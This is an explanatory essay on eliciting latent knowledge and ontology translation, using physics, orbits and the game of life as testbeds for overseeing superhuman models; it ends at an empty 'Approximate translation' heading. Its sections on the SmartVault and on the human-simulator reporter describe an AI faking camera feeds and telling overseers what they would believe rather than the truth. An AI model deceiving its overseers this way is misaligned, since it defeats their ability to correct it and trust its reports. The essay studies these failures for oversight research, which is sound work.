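# Physics as a testbed for translating the ontologies of superhuman models

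## What is an ontology mismatch, and why does it matter for oversight?

In AI safety, an ontology is the set of objects, quantities and relations that a person or model uses to represent the world. Someone watching a kitchen thinks of cups, a table and a kettle about to boil. A neural network that forecasts video of the same kitchen could predict the steam from quantities that nobody has named, without representing the kettle separately. An ontology mismatch exists when terms in one ontology have no simple counterpart in the other, so anyone who wants to learn from the network what is happening in the kitchen has to translate. Overseers of a future AI system may face the same task with much more at stake, because the system could use concepts that people lack to work out important facts about events that people cannot check for themselves. Physics looks like a place to practise this translation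 because physicists know the right answers in advance and already write the same law in several very different forms, and because networks trained on physical data sometimes represent correct physics in an unexpected form.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems safe, give an example of a mismatch small enough to write out. A human wants to know where a diamond is and has a handful of answers in mind: inside the vault, inside a robber's pack, out of the country. The model has no variable for the diamond's whereabouts. It has one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each is whatever occupies that point, such as air, steel or diamond. Write w(x, y, z) for that value. A simple function then links the two descriptions. It goes through all the points,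 keeps those where w(x, y, z) = diamond, and checks which of the human's options their coordinates fall under:

- location = "inside the vault" if those points lie within the vault's walls;
- location = "out of the country" if those points lie beyond the border;
- and so on for the other options.

This function is a translation map, which converts a model's internal states into values of human quantities. It can't be reversed, because countless arrangements of matter give the same answer, "inside the vault". The function is short mainly because somebody has already labelled one of the model's values "diamond". Even with that label, "inside a robber's pack" is harder to compute than "inside the vault", because a pack moves and the function must first find it among the points. If the model stored atoms instead of materials, the function would also need a description of diamond as a particular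 lattice of carbon.

### The SmartVault

The diamond comes from a thought experiment that shows why an overseer would want the translation. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects the diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that uses the camera's observations so far to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People watch forecast videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose forecast that model scores highest.

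Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some produce a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, while others produce the same video by putting a fake on the pedestal or tampering with the camera. Both get the same score, so the search does not favor the plans that keep the diamond safe. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they do not want to rely on this. Extra sensors may fail against a sufficiently capable system, and an owner who must keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position.

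The predictor itself may contain the information that overseers lack. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has swapped the stone for a fake, then its computation must somehow account for the swap. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. The most useful sign for an experimenter is a feature of the model's computation that robustly tracks the fact, and whose tracking partly explains why the model predicts well. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot observe.

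Overseers can have all of a machine's data and still miss a fact because they cannot interpret the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a drone that steers by camera and by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. The operator receives the same LiDAR points as the drone but cannot interpret them, while the drone's model can use them to infer the size and shape of the objects around it.

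### Two reporters that fit the same data

ARC's researchers imagine questioning the predictor through a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and learns to answer human questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anyone to spot, and people label what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer tell what happened.

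Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the second's probabilities depend on the first's value. The predictor fixes the variables for the opening video and the planned actions, then computes probabilities for everything else, including the later video. The human has a different net, with variables such as "the diamond is in the room".

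Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator. It uses a function like the one above to compute the value of each of the human's variables from the values of the predictor's variables, then reads the answer off from those. Training could also produce the human simulator, which ignores nearly all of the predictor's internal state. It uses only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor has forecast, to compute what a human who saw them would conclude.

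| In the vault | On camera | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a hacked camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, where both reporters score perfectly, so training does not favour the honest one. If the human labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores higher than the honest one. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Researchers still use this pair of reporters to think about current language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, starts from the pair and proposes training a model under many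 grades of oversight, so that in deployment the model can draw on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator.

### Why a mismatch makes the direct translator hard to specify

If the predictor used the human's variables, the direct translator would only have to copy them. With a mismatch, it needs functions that map the predictor's variables to the human's, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot state precisely what those functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality. A correct translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human's variables, but nobody can write down the step through reality.

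Overseers may not be able to rely on training to find the functions by itself, even if it favours simple reporters. A direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human thinks. But the simulator stays the same size when the predictor gets bigger, while the translator gets longer with every layer of description that separates the predictor from the human. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. Translating the answer is fairly easy if the predictor represents rigid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder again with atoms and then fields. At some point imitating a human becomes the simpler policy. Christiano and colleagues grant that this particular sequence is unrealistic and cannot go on for ever, but they think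 that other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

One idea for getting better labels is for humans to adopt the predictor's superior model of the world and then label the difficult cases themselves. But the best available model may not contain the concepts "diamond" and "robber", in which case people who adopted it could label only the observations. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving us the code that simulates our universe. If someone found the true correspondence between the code and ordinary life, it might be obvious that it was right, but we lack an account of how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might be given.

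*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an "ontology translation" as a linear map. Let λ̂ stand for the strengths of the model's features over some course of events, and λ for the strengths of the human's. The translation Ψ satisfies Ψ(λ̂) = λ, so every human quantity is a weighted sum of model quantities. For example, the amount of diamond inside the vault is a sum over diamond-filled points, where each point has a weight of 1 if it lies within the walls and 0 if it does not. The paper assumes that Ψ exists, but for a large network both its existence and its linearity are open questions.

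### Ontology identification and the rest of ELK

Ontology identification means finding how the parts of an AI's world model correspond to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in which the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. *ARC's first technical report*, the note that announced the work, called learning this mapping the core difficulty.

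The rest of ELK concerns predictors that do more than inference. A trained network might build new models while it runs, or contain goal-directed procedures that training happened to produce. ARC's researchers group such cases under "learned optimization". In 2021 they could not tell whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. They were also sceptical of research that assumes away one of these difficulties to concentrate on the other, because both lines of work may miss the hard part. That warning applies to any research that studies translation in isolation, including research that uses physics as a testbed.

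The theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that a reporter can be dishonest even without an ontology mismatch, since their proof assumes that the AI and its overseers share the same set of variables. A perfect translation between ontologies would therefore not be enough to make a reporter honest. Their paper leaves open what an honest answer would be when the question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model.

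ARC's report has a similar case. An AI attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. If the guests caught flu there, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because the overseers use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no. They do not require a solution to ELK to handle such cases, only questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood the situation, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

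Christiano and colleagues loosely sort mismatches into three kinds. The AI may use a deeper physics than people do, describing the world in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. They find this picture useful but think it unlikely to happen. The AI may instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack, such as alien principles of sociology that forecast events without reference to any individual's beliefs. Or the mismatch may be messy, with neither description clearly at a higher level than the other, and perhaps nothing in the AI's that a person would recognise as an abstraction. The messy kind worries them most, and they point to large language models, in which researchers recognise some structures but fail to recognise many others. Five years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks,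 still describes concepts without a natural human description as underexplored, because most of the field studies concepts that people readily understand.

### Tools for reading a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of small pieces, or tokens, which can be fragments of words or successive measurements of a planet's position, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Call this list h. Every layer of the network updates h in two steps:

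- h′ = h + attention(h), which brings in information from other positions in the sequence;
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), in which a small network, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately.

A network's activations are the numbers its units compute while processing a particular input. If a predictor represents the stolen diamond, the representation would be in its activations. Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to a person, so researchers look for patterns across many units.

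A probe is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from the activations. For the vault, they would record h in many scenes, label each scene by whether the diamond was there, and fit weights a and b so that a·h + b predicts the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) names two weaknesses. Probing needs carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, so researchers must know beforehand what to look for. It also detects correlations, which do not establish that the network uses the quantity. Both weaknesses matter for the vault. If all the labels come from scenes that people can judge by eye, a probe that tracks whether a human would think the diamond is there fits the labels as well as one that tracks whether it is there.

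Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data. Given a table of times and distances for a falling stone, it might return d = 4.9t². *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the aim as a balance between accuracy and readability, and notes that finding the best formula is in general computationally intractable, so practical programs are designed to find a good one. Physicists can apply symbolic regression to a network's outputs or activations as well as to measurements. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into a language that humans understand, and physicists' preferred language is formulas. However, the search can use only the variables that a researcher supplies, and a short formula that matches a network's outputs need not be the one that the network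 computes.

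## Why use physics to practise translation?

The main reason to practise translation on physics is that researchers can check the results against known answers. Any physicist can tell whether a formula extracted from a network trained on falling stones is right, but almost nothing that a language model represents has a known answer to check against. Good predictions alone do not show what a network has learned. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) concerns physics-informed neural networks, which researchers train to both fit data and satisfy a differential equation. Such a network can satisfy the equation almost perfectly while its hidden layers represent something that has little to do with the system's causes. The tool therefore tests whether the trained network is consistent with relationships that physicists already know.

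Physics is also easy to experiment on. A simulator can produce as many orbits or fluid flows as a researcher needs. The researcher can rerun any of them with one thing changed, such as a doubled mass or no friction, and see whether the network's internal quantities change as they should. An overseer who wants to find out what a model knows about a real bank fraud can't rerun the fraud this way. Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Physics Steering* (2025) investigates whether they can causally manipulate the representations of Walrus, a transformer trained on a large collection of physical simulations.

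Physicists also have several correct ways to write the same law, which gives them ontology mismatches with known solutions. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point:

- Newton's version is m·a = −k·x, where a is the acceleration and −k·x is the force.
- Hamilton's version starts from the energy, H = p²/2m + kx²/2, where p is the momentum. Two rules follow from it: x changes at the rate p/m, and p changes at the rate −k·x.
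- Lagrange's version compares whole paths between two fixed endpoints. The mass takes a path for which the sum over time of ½mv² − ½kx², where v is the speed, stays the same to first order if the path changes slightly.

Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics all give the same motion. Force is a basic term in the Newtonian version, is derived from the energy in the Hamiltonian, and is not needed in the Lagrangian. A network could learn any of these versions, or one that nobody has written down. Textbooks explain how to convert between the known versions, so a physicist can check whether a translation between them is correct.

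The history of physics supplies harder cases, in which the ontology itself changed. In 1789 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier listed caloric, a weightless fluid of heat, among the elements. Physicists later replaced it with the motion of molecules, because a body does not contain a definite amount of heat. They kept temperature, which in a simple gas is proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy. Anyone translating for a future AI should expect some human terms to have a definition in the system's terms and others to refer to nothing.

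### Recognition, translation and verification

A network with unfamiliar physics presents three tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to recognise a known law in a foreign form. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) studies a transformer trained on motion-capture and radar data. These data are related by the Doppler formula f(t) = 2v(t)/λ, where f is the shift in the radar signal's frequency, v is the speed of the moving body and λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither f nor v appears in the data, so the network would have to work them out. The paper tests whether the network has learned the formula and whether its internal computation uses it. Both tests are possible because the formula is already known. Experiments that look for Newton's law of gravitation in orbit-predicting networks are also tests of recognition.

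A researcher who recognises that a network conserves energy still cannot translate its state into human quantities, such as the speed of a particular planet. That requires a translation map that gives the right value for any state of the network, including states for which nobody has the answer. The owner of the SmartVault also needs such a map, because they are asking about one diamond on one night. A map that looks sensible may also mislead. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026), a case study of Walrus, warns that features which seem interpretable to people can be artefacts of how researchers probe a model.

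The remaining task is to verify what a network is doing without translating it. A physicist can check a forecast orbit by adding up its energy at each moment, whatever the network does inside. More ambitiously, an overseer might establish that the diamond appears on camera for the same reason as always, without learning how the predictor represents that reason. ARC has put most of its effort into this alternative to translation. The idea grew out of thought experiments about physics, which alignment researchers used well before anyone looked for laws inside trained networks.

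### An agent that wants diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many early entries on AI alignment, asks how to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple. Measuring success only requires counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to define human happiness. The program also has unlimited computing power, but the article identifies two remaining obstacles.

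- *Unknown substrate.* The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but something else may lie beneath quarks.
- *Unknown representation.* The programmers may know exactly what diamonds are and still not know how to find them inside the agent's model of the world.

The second obstacle is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards. Each hypothesis is an arbitrary program whose outputs are easy to interpret, because they have to match the data from the agent's webcam. But there is no general rule for identifying what represents diamonds in the rest of the program, even if it models the world accurately down to the atom. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would not help, because it could take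 over the webcam and show itself pictures.

Arbital removes this obstacle by fiat. A variant called AIXI-atomic considers only universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist might have imagined them in 1900. Every hypothesis uses the same format, in which a carbon atom is an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The agent's goal is then a short piece of code:

amount of diamond = number of type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects.

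In our universe, which is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, this agent observes the results of quantum experiments and looks for the simplest hypothesis that fits them. None of its hypotheses contains nuclei or quantum fields as basic things, so its best hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. Under that hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are only data in the computer, not type-6 objects, so the agent acts to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Arbital does not try to predict what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

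The agent can still make excellent forecasts, because the imagined computer gets quantum physics right. Only the link between its goal and the world has broken. An agent that gave zero probability to every universe made of quarks would act exactly like one that believed in such universes but valued them all equally. In both cases, the agent's possible effects on real diamonds would not influence its choices.

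A person who learned nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and had no candidate formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Defining carbon by its six protons also leaves edge cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts, and some of these depend on what people value.

A commenter on the article objected that the example is misleading because it is too easy. According to the commenter, it tempts people to write down a model of the world and define diamond inside it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for realistic goals. An agent that had learned what a "programmer" is from experience could, the commenter argued, use the same method to find programmers again after its physics changed. The commenter said the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded the same way. This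 is a strong objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a picture of how AI would fail, since nobody would build such a system. But the translation problem remains, because learning a concept from labelled examples still leaves the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

Arbital also predicts that the problem will arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model an aeroplane as wings for aerodynamics and as atoms for chemistry, and would change its representation whenever it found a more efficient one. If so, it is reasonable to study mismatches in today's networks, even when the physics they have learned is centuries old.

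### Finding gliders

One remedy that Arbital lists is to identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. In late 2022, ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* worked through a version of this idea in a toy universe. The game of life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that all update together. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square right and one square down every four steps in empty space.

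Some scientists observe this universe without knowing its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each sensor reports whether its cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this "A-B pattern" on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They guess that something travels from A to B and name it a glider, with no idea that it consists of cells.

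They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors would report. The model reproduces the surprising frequency of A-B patterns, so gliders must appear somewhere in its computation, but nothing in the model is labelled "glider".

ARC proposes to find them by looking for the reason that the model produces so many A-B patterns. By "reason", ARC means a heuristic argument, which is an estimate that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Unlike a proof, it can be wrong, and further argument can revise it. The crudest version treats every cell as independent at every step. On this assumption, the chance that a cell is alive falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two, then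 keeps falling sharply. The 0.75% figure is already well off, because neighbouring cells are strongly correlated by then. More importantly, the argument implies that the sensors are independent too, so it explains none of the excess A-B patterns.

A better argument describes how an A-B pattern comes about:

- The random starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. (Five given cells are all alive with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and a glider heading in one direction takes four shapes in turn.)
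- The cells ahead of the glider are probably empty, as the crude argument implies.
- If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 25 × 4 = 100 steps later, through B.

This gives a rate of about 0.004% per timestep. The estimate is forty times the rate expected if the sensors were independent but less than half the observed rate, partly because it leaves out gliders that form after the start. ARC says it would be easy to improve. More importantly, the argument now refers to particular events inside the model.

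A program can use those events to detect gliders. Given a new A-B pattern, it checks whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear. If both are true, the argument applies to this case, and the program reports a glider. If not, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. The scientists could read such a short argument and work out what a glider is, but ARC does not want to rely on anyone understanding an argument about a model with trillions of parameters. The program can answer a question in the scientists' terms even if none of them learns that gliders are made of cells.

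### Acorns and glider guns

A fuller argument would cover every way an A-B pattern can arise. ARC imagines that the pattern arises from gliders in 0.004% of timesteps, from pure coincidence in 0.0001%, and from acorns in 0.000001%. Acorns are small patterns that grow into a large mess of cells, which might happen to set off both sensors. A detector built on this argument would accept all three causes. The scientists can easily exclude coincidences by asking only for an explanation of the correlation between the sensors, since coincidences add nothing to it. This would not exclude acorns, which contribute a little to the correlation.

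ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the general remedy. Suppose the effect has N separate causes with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and that bad causes make up less than a fraction ε of the total. Any set S of causes is then "plausibly good" if it still explains nearly everything:

Σ_{k in S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to explain it, so nobody has to say in advance which cause is which. If gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and acorns 0.01%, and the scientists set ε, the share that can go unexplained, at 0.1%, then a set without acorns still explains enough and the detector flags every acorn. Every good enough set has to include gliders, so the detector doesn't flag them.

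The same caution produces false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms kept objects in place and ε were one in a billion, the detector could drop any one of them and would then flag an ordinary case. Worse, someone could pick an irrelevant fact about the new case that was rare in training, such as the state of two particular cells, and split the glider argument into one part for when the fact holds and one for when it doesn't. The second part explains nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the detector would flag every new case. ARC hoped to use the structure of the arguments to rule out such splits, since the glider argument never uses the irrelevant fact, but had no method for doing so.

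A glider gun, an arrangement of cells that fires a stream of gliders, causes a different problem. Each of these gliders can produce an A-B pattern, and any scientist would want to count them as gliders. But the argument includes the claim that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, and these did not, so the detector rejects them. A clever new defence of the vault can be rejected in the same way. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, a plan that stops a real thief can look as abnormal as one that fakes the camera feed. ARC considers this much more severe than the occasional false alarm, because a solution to eliciting latent knowledge has to work in new situations.

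The proposed fix is to look for the latest common cause of both sensors firing. A glider from a gun and a glider from the random start have different origins, but their histories are the same once they reach A. On a new case, the scientists would require an explanation to cover the correlation in training and, separately, why A fired and why B fired. If every such explanation also accounts for A and B firing together, the case counts as a glider. Two unrelated gliders that hit A and B 100 steps apart would fail this test, because each firing can be explained without the other. For the vault, the owner could combine a camera with a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence succeeds, the diamond's presence affects both sensors, whereas a thief has to tamper with each. ARC was "just not sure if it will work", partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

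### Why the lesson might carry over

ARC chose physics because it makes the idea of hidden structure easy to grasp, and the game of life because it is simpler than real physics. The intended target was messier AI systems, and the method does not require the model to be a simulation or to have a variable for the thing in question. One predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object with constant properties, while another might track photons bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC expects that in either model the diamond keeps appearing on camera for some reason, and that it appears for a different reason when a fake conceals a theft. If that is right, an overseer who doesn't know which model is in use can still ask whether the diamond appears for the usual reason.

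Concepts defined in this way have some odd boundaries. In a detailed physical model, a strawberry would be whatever normally causes the red colour, the seeds and the flavour to occur together. An atom-for-atom replica would not count, because a copying machine caused its properties to occur together. The glider post describes this as seeming like a bug at first but later seeming correct, because an AI asked to move someone across town should not kill them and build a copy at the other end. For strawberries, many people would still consider it a bug. A physicist who asked for the chemical composition of the strawberry on a plate would certainly get the wrong answer if it were a replica.

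ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* also gives a reason for doubt. Gliders take little compute to find. The rules of the game fit into perhaps 200 bits, and an explanation may involve a pattern far more complicated than the rules. But gliders explain the correlation only because they appear often in random grids, so a search that uses no more compute than running the model will find them. It is a conjecture that explanations of a trained network are as easy to find. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument for this conjecture nor a clear counterexample, and named it as the main technical risk in the plan.

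ARC also suggested running the thought experiment as a real one, on a 100 × 100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75) and an agent that can insert gliders at the edge. The task is to distinguish one glider crossing the grid from two gliders timed to look like one. ARC says this would be an easy test of eliciting latent knowledge, because in such a small world a human simulator is no simpler to learn than a direct translator. It would be a harder test of methods that work from the reasons for a model's behaviour.

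### Heuristic arguments since 2022

Cumulant propagation is the neural-network counterpart of the glider calculation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first are averages, the second are covariances between pairs of units, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes those of each layer in turn. Tracking only the averages is like treating every cell as independent, and each higher order adds dependencies that the lower orders leave out.

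Detecting abnormal reasons in actual language models has proved difficult. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried many kinds of detector. Some discriminated well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks, and they concluded that high-stakes use would probably need better methods. In its early experiments on language models, ARC tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. Jacob Hilton of ARC reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using the internals of small transformers did better than random sampling but worse than the best black-box methods.

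In 2025, ARC moved to simpler networks and a more precise goal. *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as producing an estimate from a network's structure that is at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time. For safety, the appeal is in estimating the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the chance of all three, while someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC expects that explanations of real networks may be as large as the networks themselves and just as incomprehensible to people, so this approach leaves the explanations for an algorithm to use and gives up on translating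 them into human terms.

Researchers have made solid progress on the simplest case, a network with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They prove that, for small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no gliders. The methods also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, the competition platform that is running a contest with ARC to improve them. The prize pool is at least $100,000, according to ARC's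 *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

The glider detector has become a lower priority for ARC. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is "mostly on the back burner" and says that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has also changed what it means by "explanation". In its *AlgZoo*, an explanation amounts to an estimate, derived from a model's structure, of how well the model performs its training task. Such an estimate is useful, but it does not by itself tell anyone whether the diamond is in the vault.

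ARC still justifies its programme by comparison with physics. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the organisation's executive director writes that when simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, people eventually work out why, and can then predict the result by analysis. Nobody can yet do this for the rate at which a large language model solves mathematics problems. The director thinks good explanations of trained networks very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

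## What makes a translation between two descriptions correct?

An overseer needs a way to tell a correct translation map from a wrong one that looks just as sensible. Let s be the complete internal state of a model at some moment, and let T(s) be the human quantities that the map T assigns to that state, such as a planet's position and velocity. A correct T should meet three conditions:

- *Observations.* T(s) implies the same sensor readings that the model forecasts from s. If T puts the planet to the left of its star while the model forecasts a picture with the planet on the right, T is wrong.
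- *Dynamics.* Let F be the rule that moves the model's state forward by some length of time, and G the human law for the same length of time. Translating and then applying G gives the same result as applying F and then translating: T(F(s)) = G(T(s)).
- *Interventions.* The two descriptions still agree after someone changes the same thing in both, such as the mass of the star.

### One orbit in two descriptions

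A planet follows an ellipse around a star. One way to describe its state is to give the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. The semi-major axis a is half the ellipse's longest diameter. The eccentricity e is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. An angle E marks the planet's place, from 0° at the point closest to the star to 180° at the farthest. Newton's description instead uses the distance r from the star, the speed v and the force per unit mass f. The conversion is:

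- r = a(1 − e cos E)
- v² = GM(2/r − 1/a)
- f = GM/r²

GM is the gravitational constant multiplied by the star's mass. In units where GM = 1 and a = 1, an orbit with e = 0.5 has these values:

| | Closest point | Halfway | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle E | 0° | 90° | 180° |
| Time since the closest point | 0 | 1.071 | 3.142 |
| Distance r | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Speed v | 1.732 | 1 | 0.577 |
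| Force per unit mass f | 4 | 1 | 0.444 |

The shape of the orbit does not determine the force, since a and e are the same in all three columns while the force changes by a factor of nine. The shape and the planet's position on the ellipse together determine the force if GM is known. GM is needed because a planet around a star four times as heavy could follow the same ellipse at twice the speed, with four times the force at every point. Without timings, a drawing of the ellipse is not enough to identify even the kind of force. Newton showed that a body also moves in an ellipse if a force proportional to distance pulls it towards the ellipse's centre. That body would have the same speed at both ends of the long axis, whereas this planet moves three times as fast at one end as at the other.

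The map from shape and position to force is nonlinear. In the table, the distance grows in equal steps from left to right, so a straight-line rule that was right at both ends would give a force of 2.222 in the middle, where the true value is 1. Anyone who looks for Newton's law inside a trained network has to allow for this nonlinearity, because a linear probe for force would fit badly if the network stored only a, e and E, even though the network would have everything needed to compute the force.

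The dynamics condition holds exactly here. In the shape description, a and e stay constant, and E changes so that E − e sin E, with E in radians, grows steadily by 1 per unit of time. Starting from the closest point, E reaches 90° after 1.571 − 0.5 = 1.071 units, and T converts the result to a distance of 1 and a speed of 1. Translating the starting state first gives a distance of 0.5 and a speed of 1.732 at right angles to the line to the star. Applying Newton's law in small steps for 1.071 units then brings the planet to the same place with the same velocity.

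This condition cannot test some human quantities in isolation. Suppose T returned only the force. At the halfway point the force is 1 whether the planet is moving outwards or inwards, but a moment later it has fallen in one case and risen in the other, so no rule G could predict the next force from the present force alone. "The diamond is in the vault" has the same problem, because whether the diamond will be there tomorrow depends on locks and thieves. The condition can test that statement only as part of a larger human description that includes the locks and thieves.

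Some wrong maps also satisfy the equation exactly. One is the correct T followed by half an orbit under Newton's law, which gives where the planet will be 3.142 time units from now. It satisfies the equation because the extra half orbit can come before or after the step with the same result. But when the force is 4, this map gives a force of 0.444. The observations condition rules it out, because a telescope shows the planet at its closest point.

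### What interventions add

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the intervention condition a general form. They treat each description as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention I overrides some of the rules. Write M_I for the AI's model after the intervention, H for the human model, and ω(I) for the matching intervention in human terms. If Solve(·) stands for the values that all the variables then take, the condition is

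T(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

Suppose the star's mass suddenly doubles when the planet is at its farthest point. The planet's position and speed do not change at that instant, but the force doubles from 0.444 to 0.889. The planet starts on a new ellipse with a = 0.857 and e = 0.75, so its closest distance to the star falls from 0.5 to 0.214. Someone who had fitted T only to data from the original star might have built GM = 1 into it without noticing. That map would have passed the other two tests as long as the mass stayed the same, but it would still give a force of 0.444 after the change.

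Researchers can also intervene on the model's own numbers. If they set e to 0 when the planet is at its closest point and leave a at 1, the orbit becomes a circle. In Newton's terms, the distance changes from 0.5 to 1 and the speed from 1.732 to 1. One change in the model can therefore correspond to several changes in human terms, and ω has to translate it into all of them.

The orbit conversion loses no information once it includes the direction of the long axis and the direction of travel, so it also works in reverse. Geiger and colleagues regard two models related by such a conversion as equivalent descriptions of the same causal setup. They also allow maps that discard detail, like the one from diamond-filled points to "inside the vault".

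*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the model each human variable is represented. A stricter standard, called constructive abstraction, requires every human variable to have its own block of model variables, with no overlap between blocks. The orbit conversion would fail this standard despite being exact, because distance and speed both depend on a, e and E. Someone would have to rewrite the model in different variables before the conversion could pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that several maps can link the same pair of causal models.

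### Approximate translation

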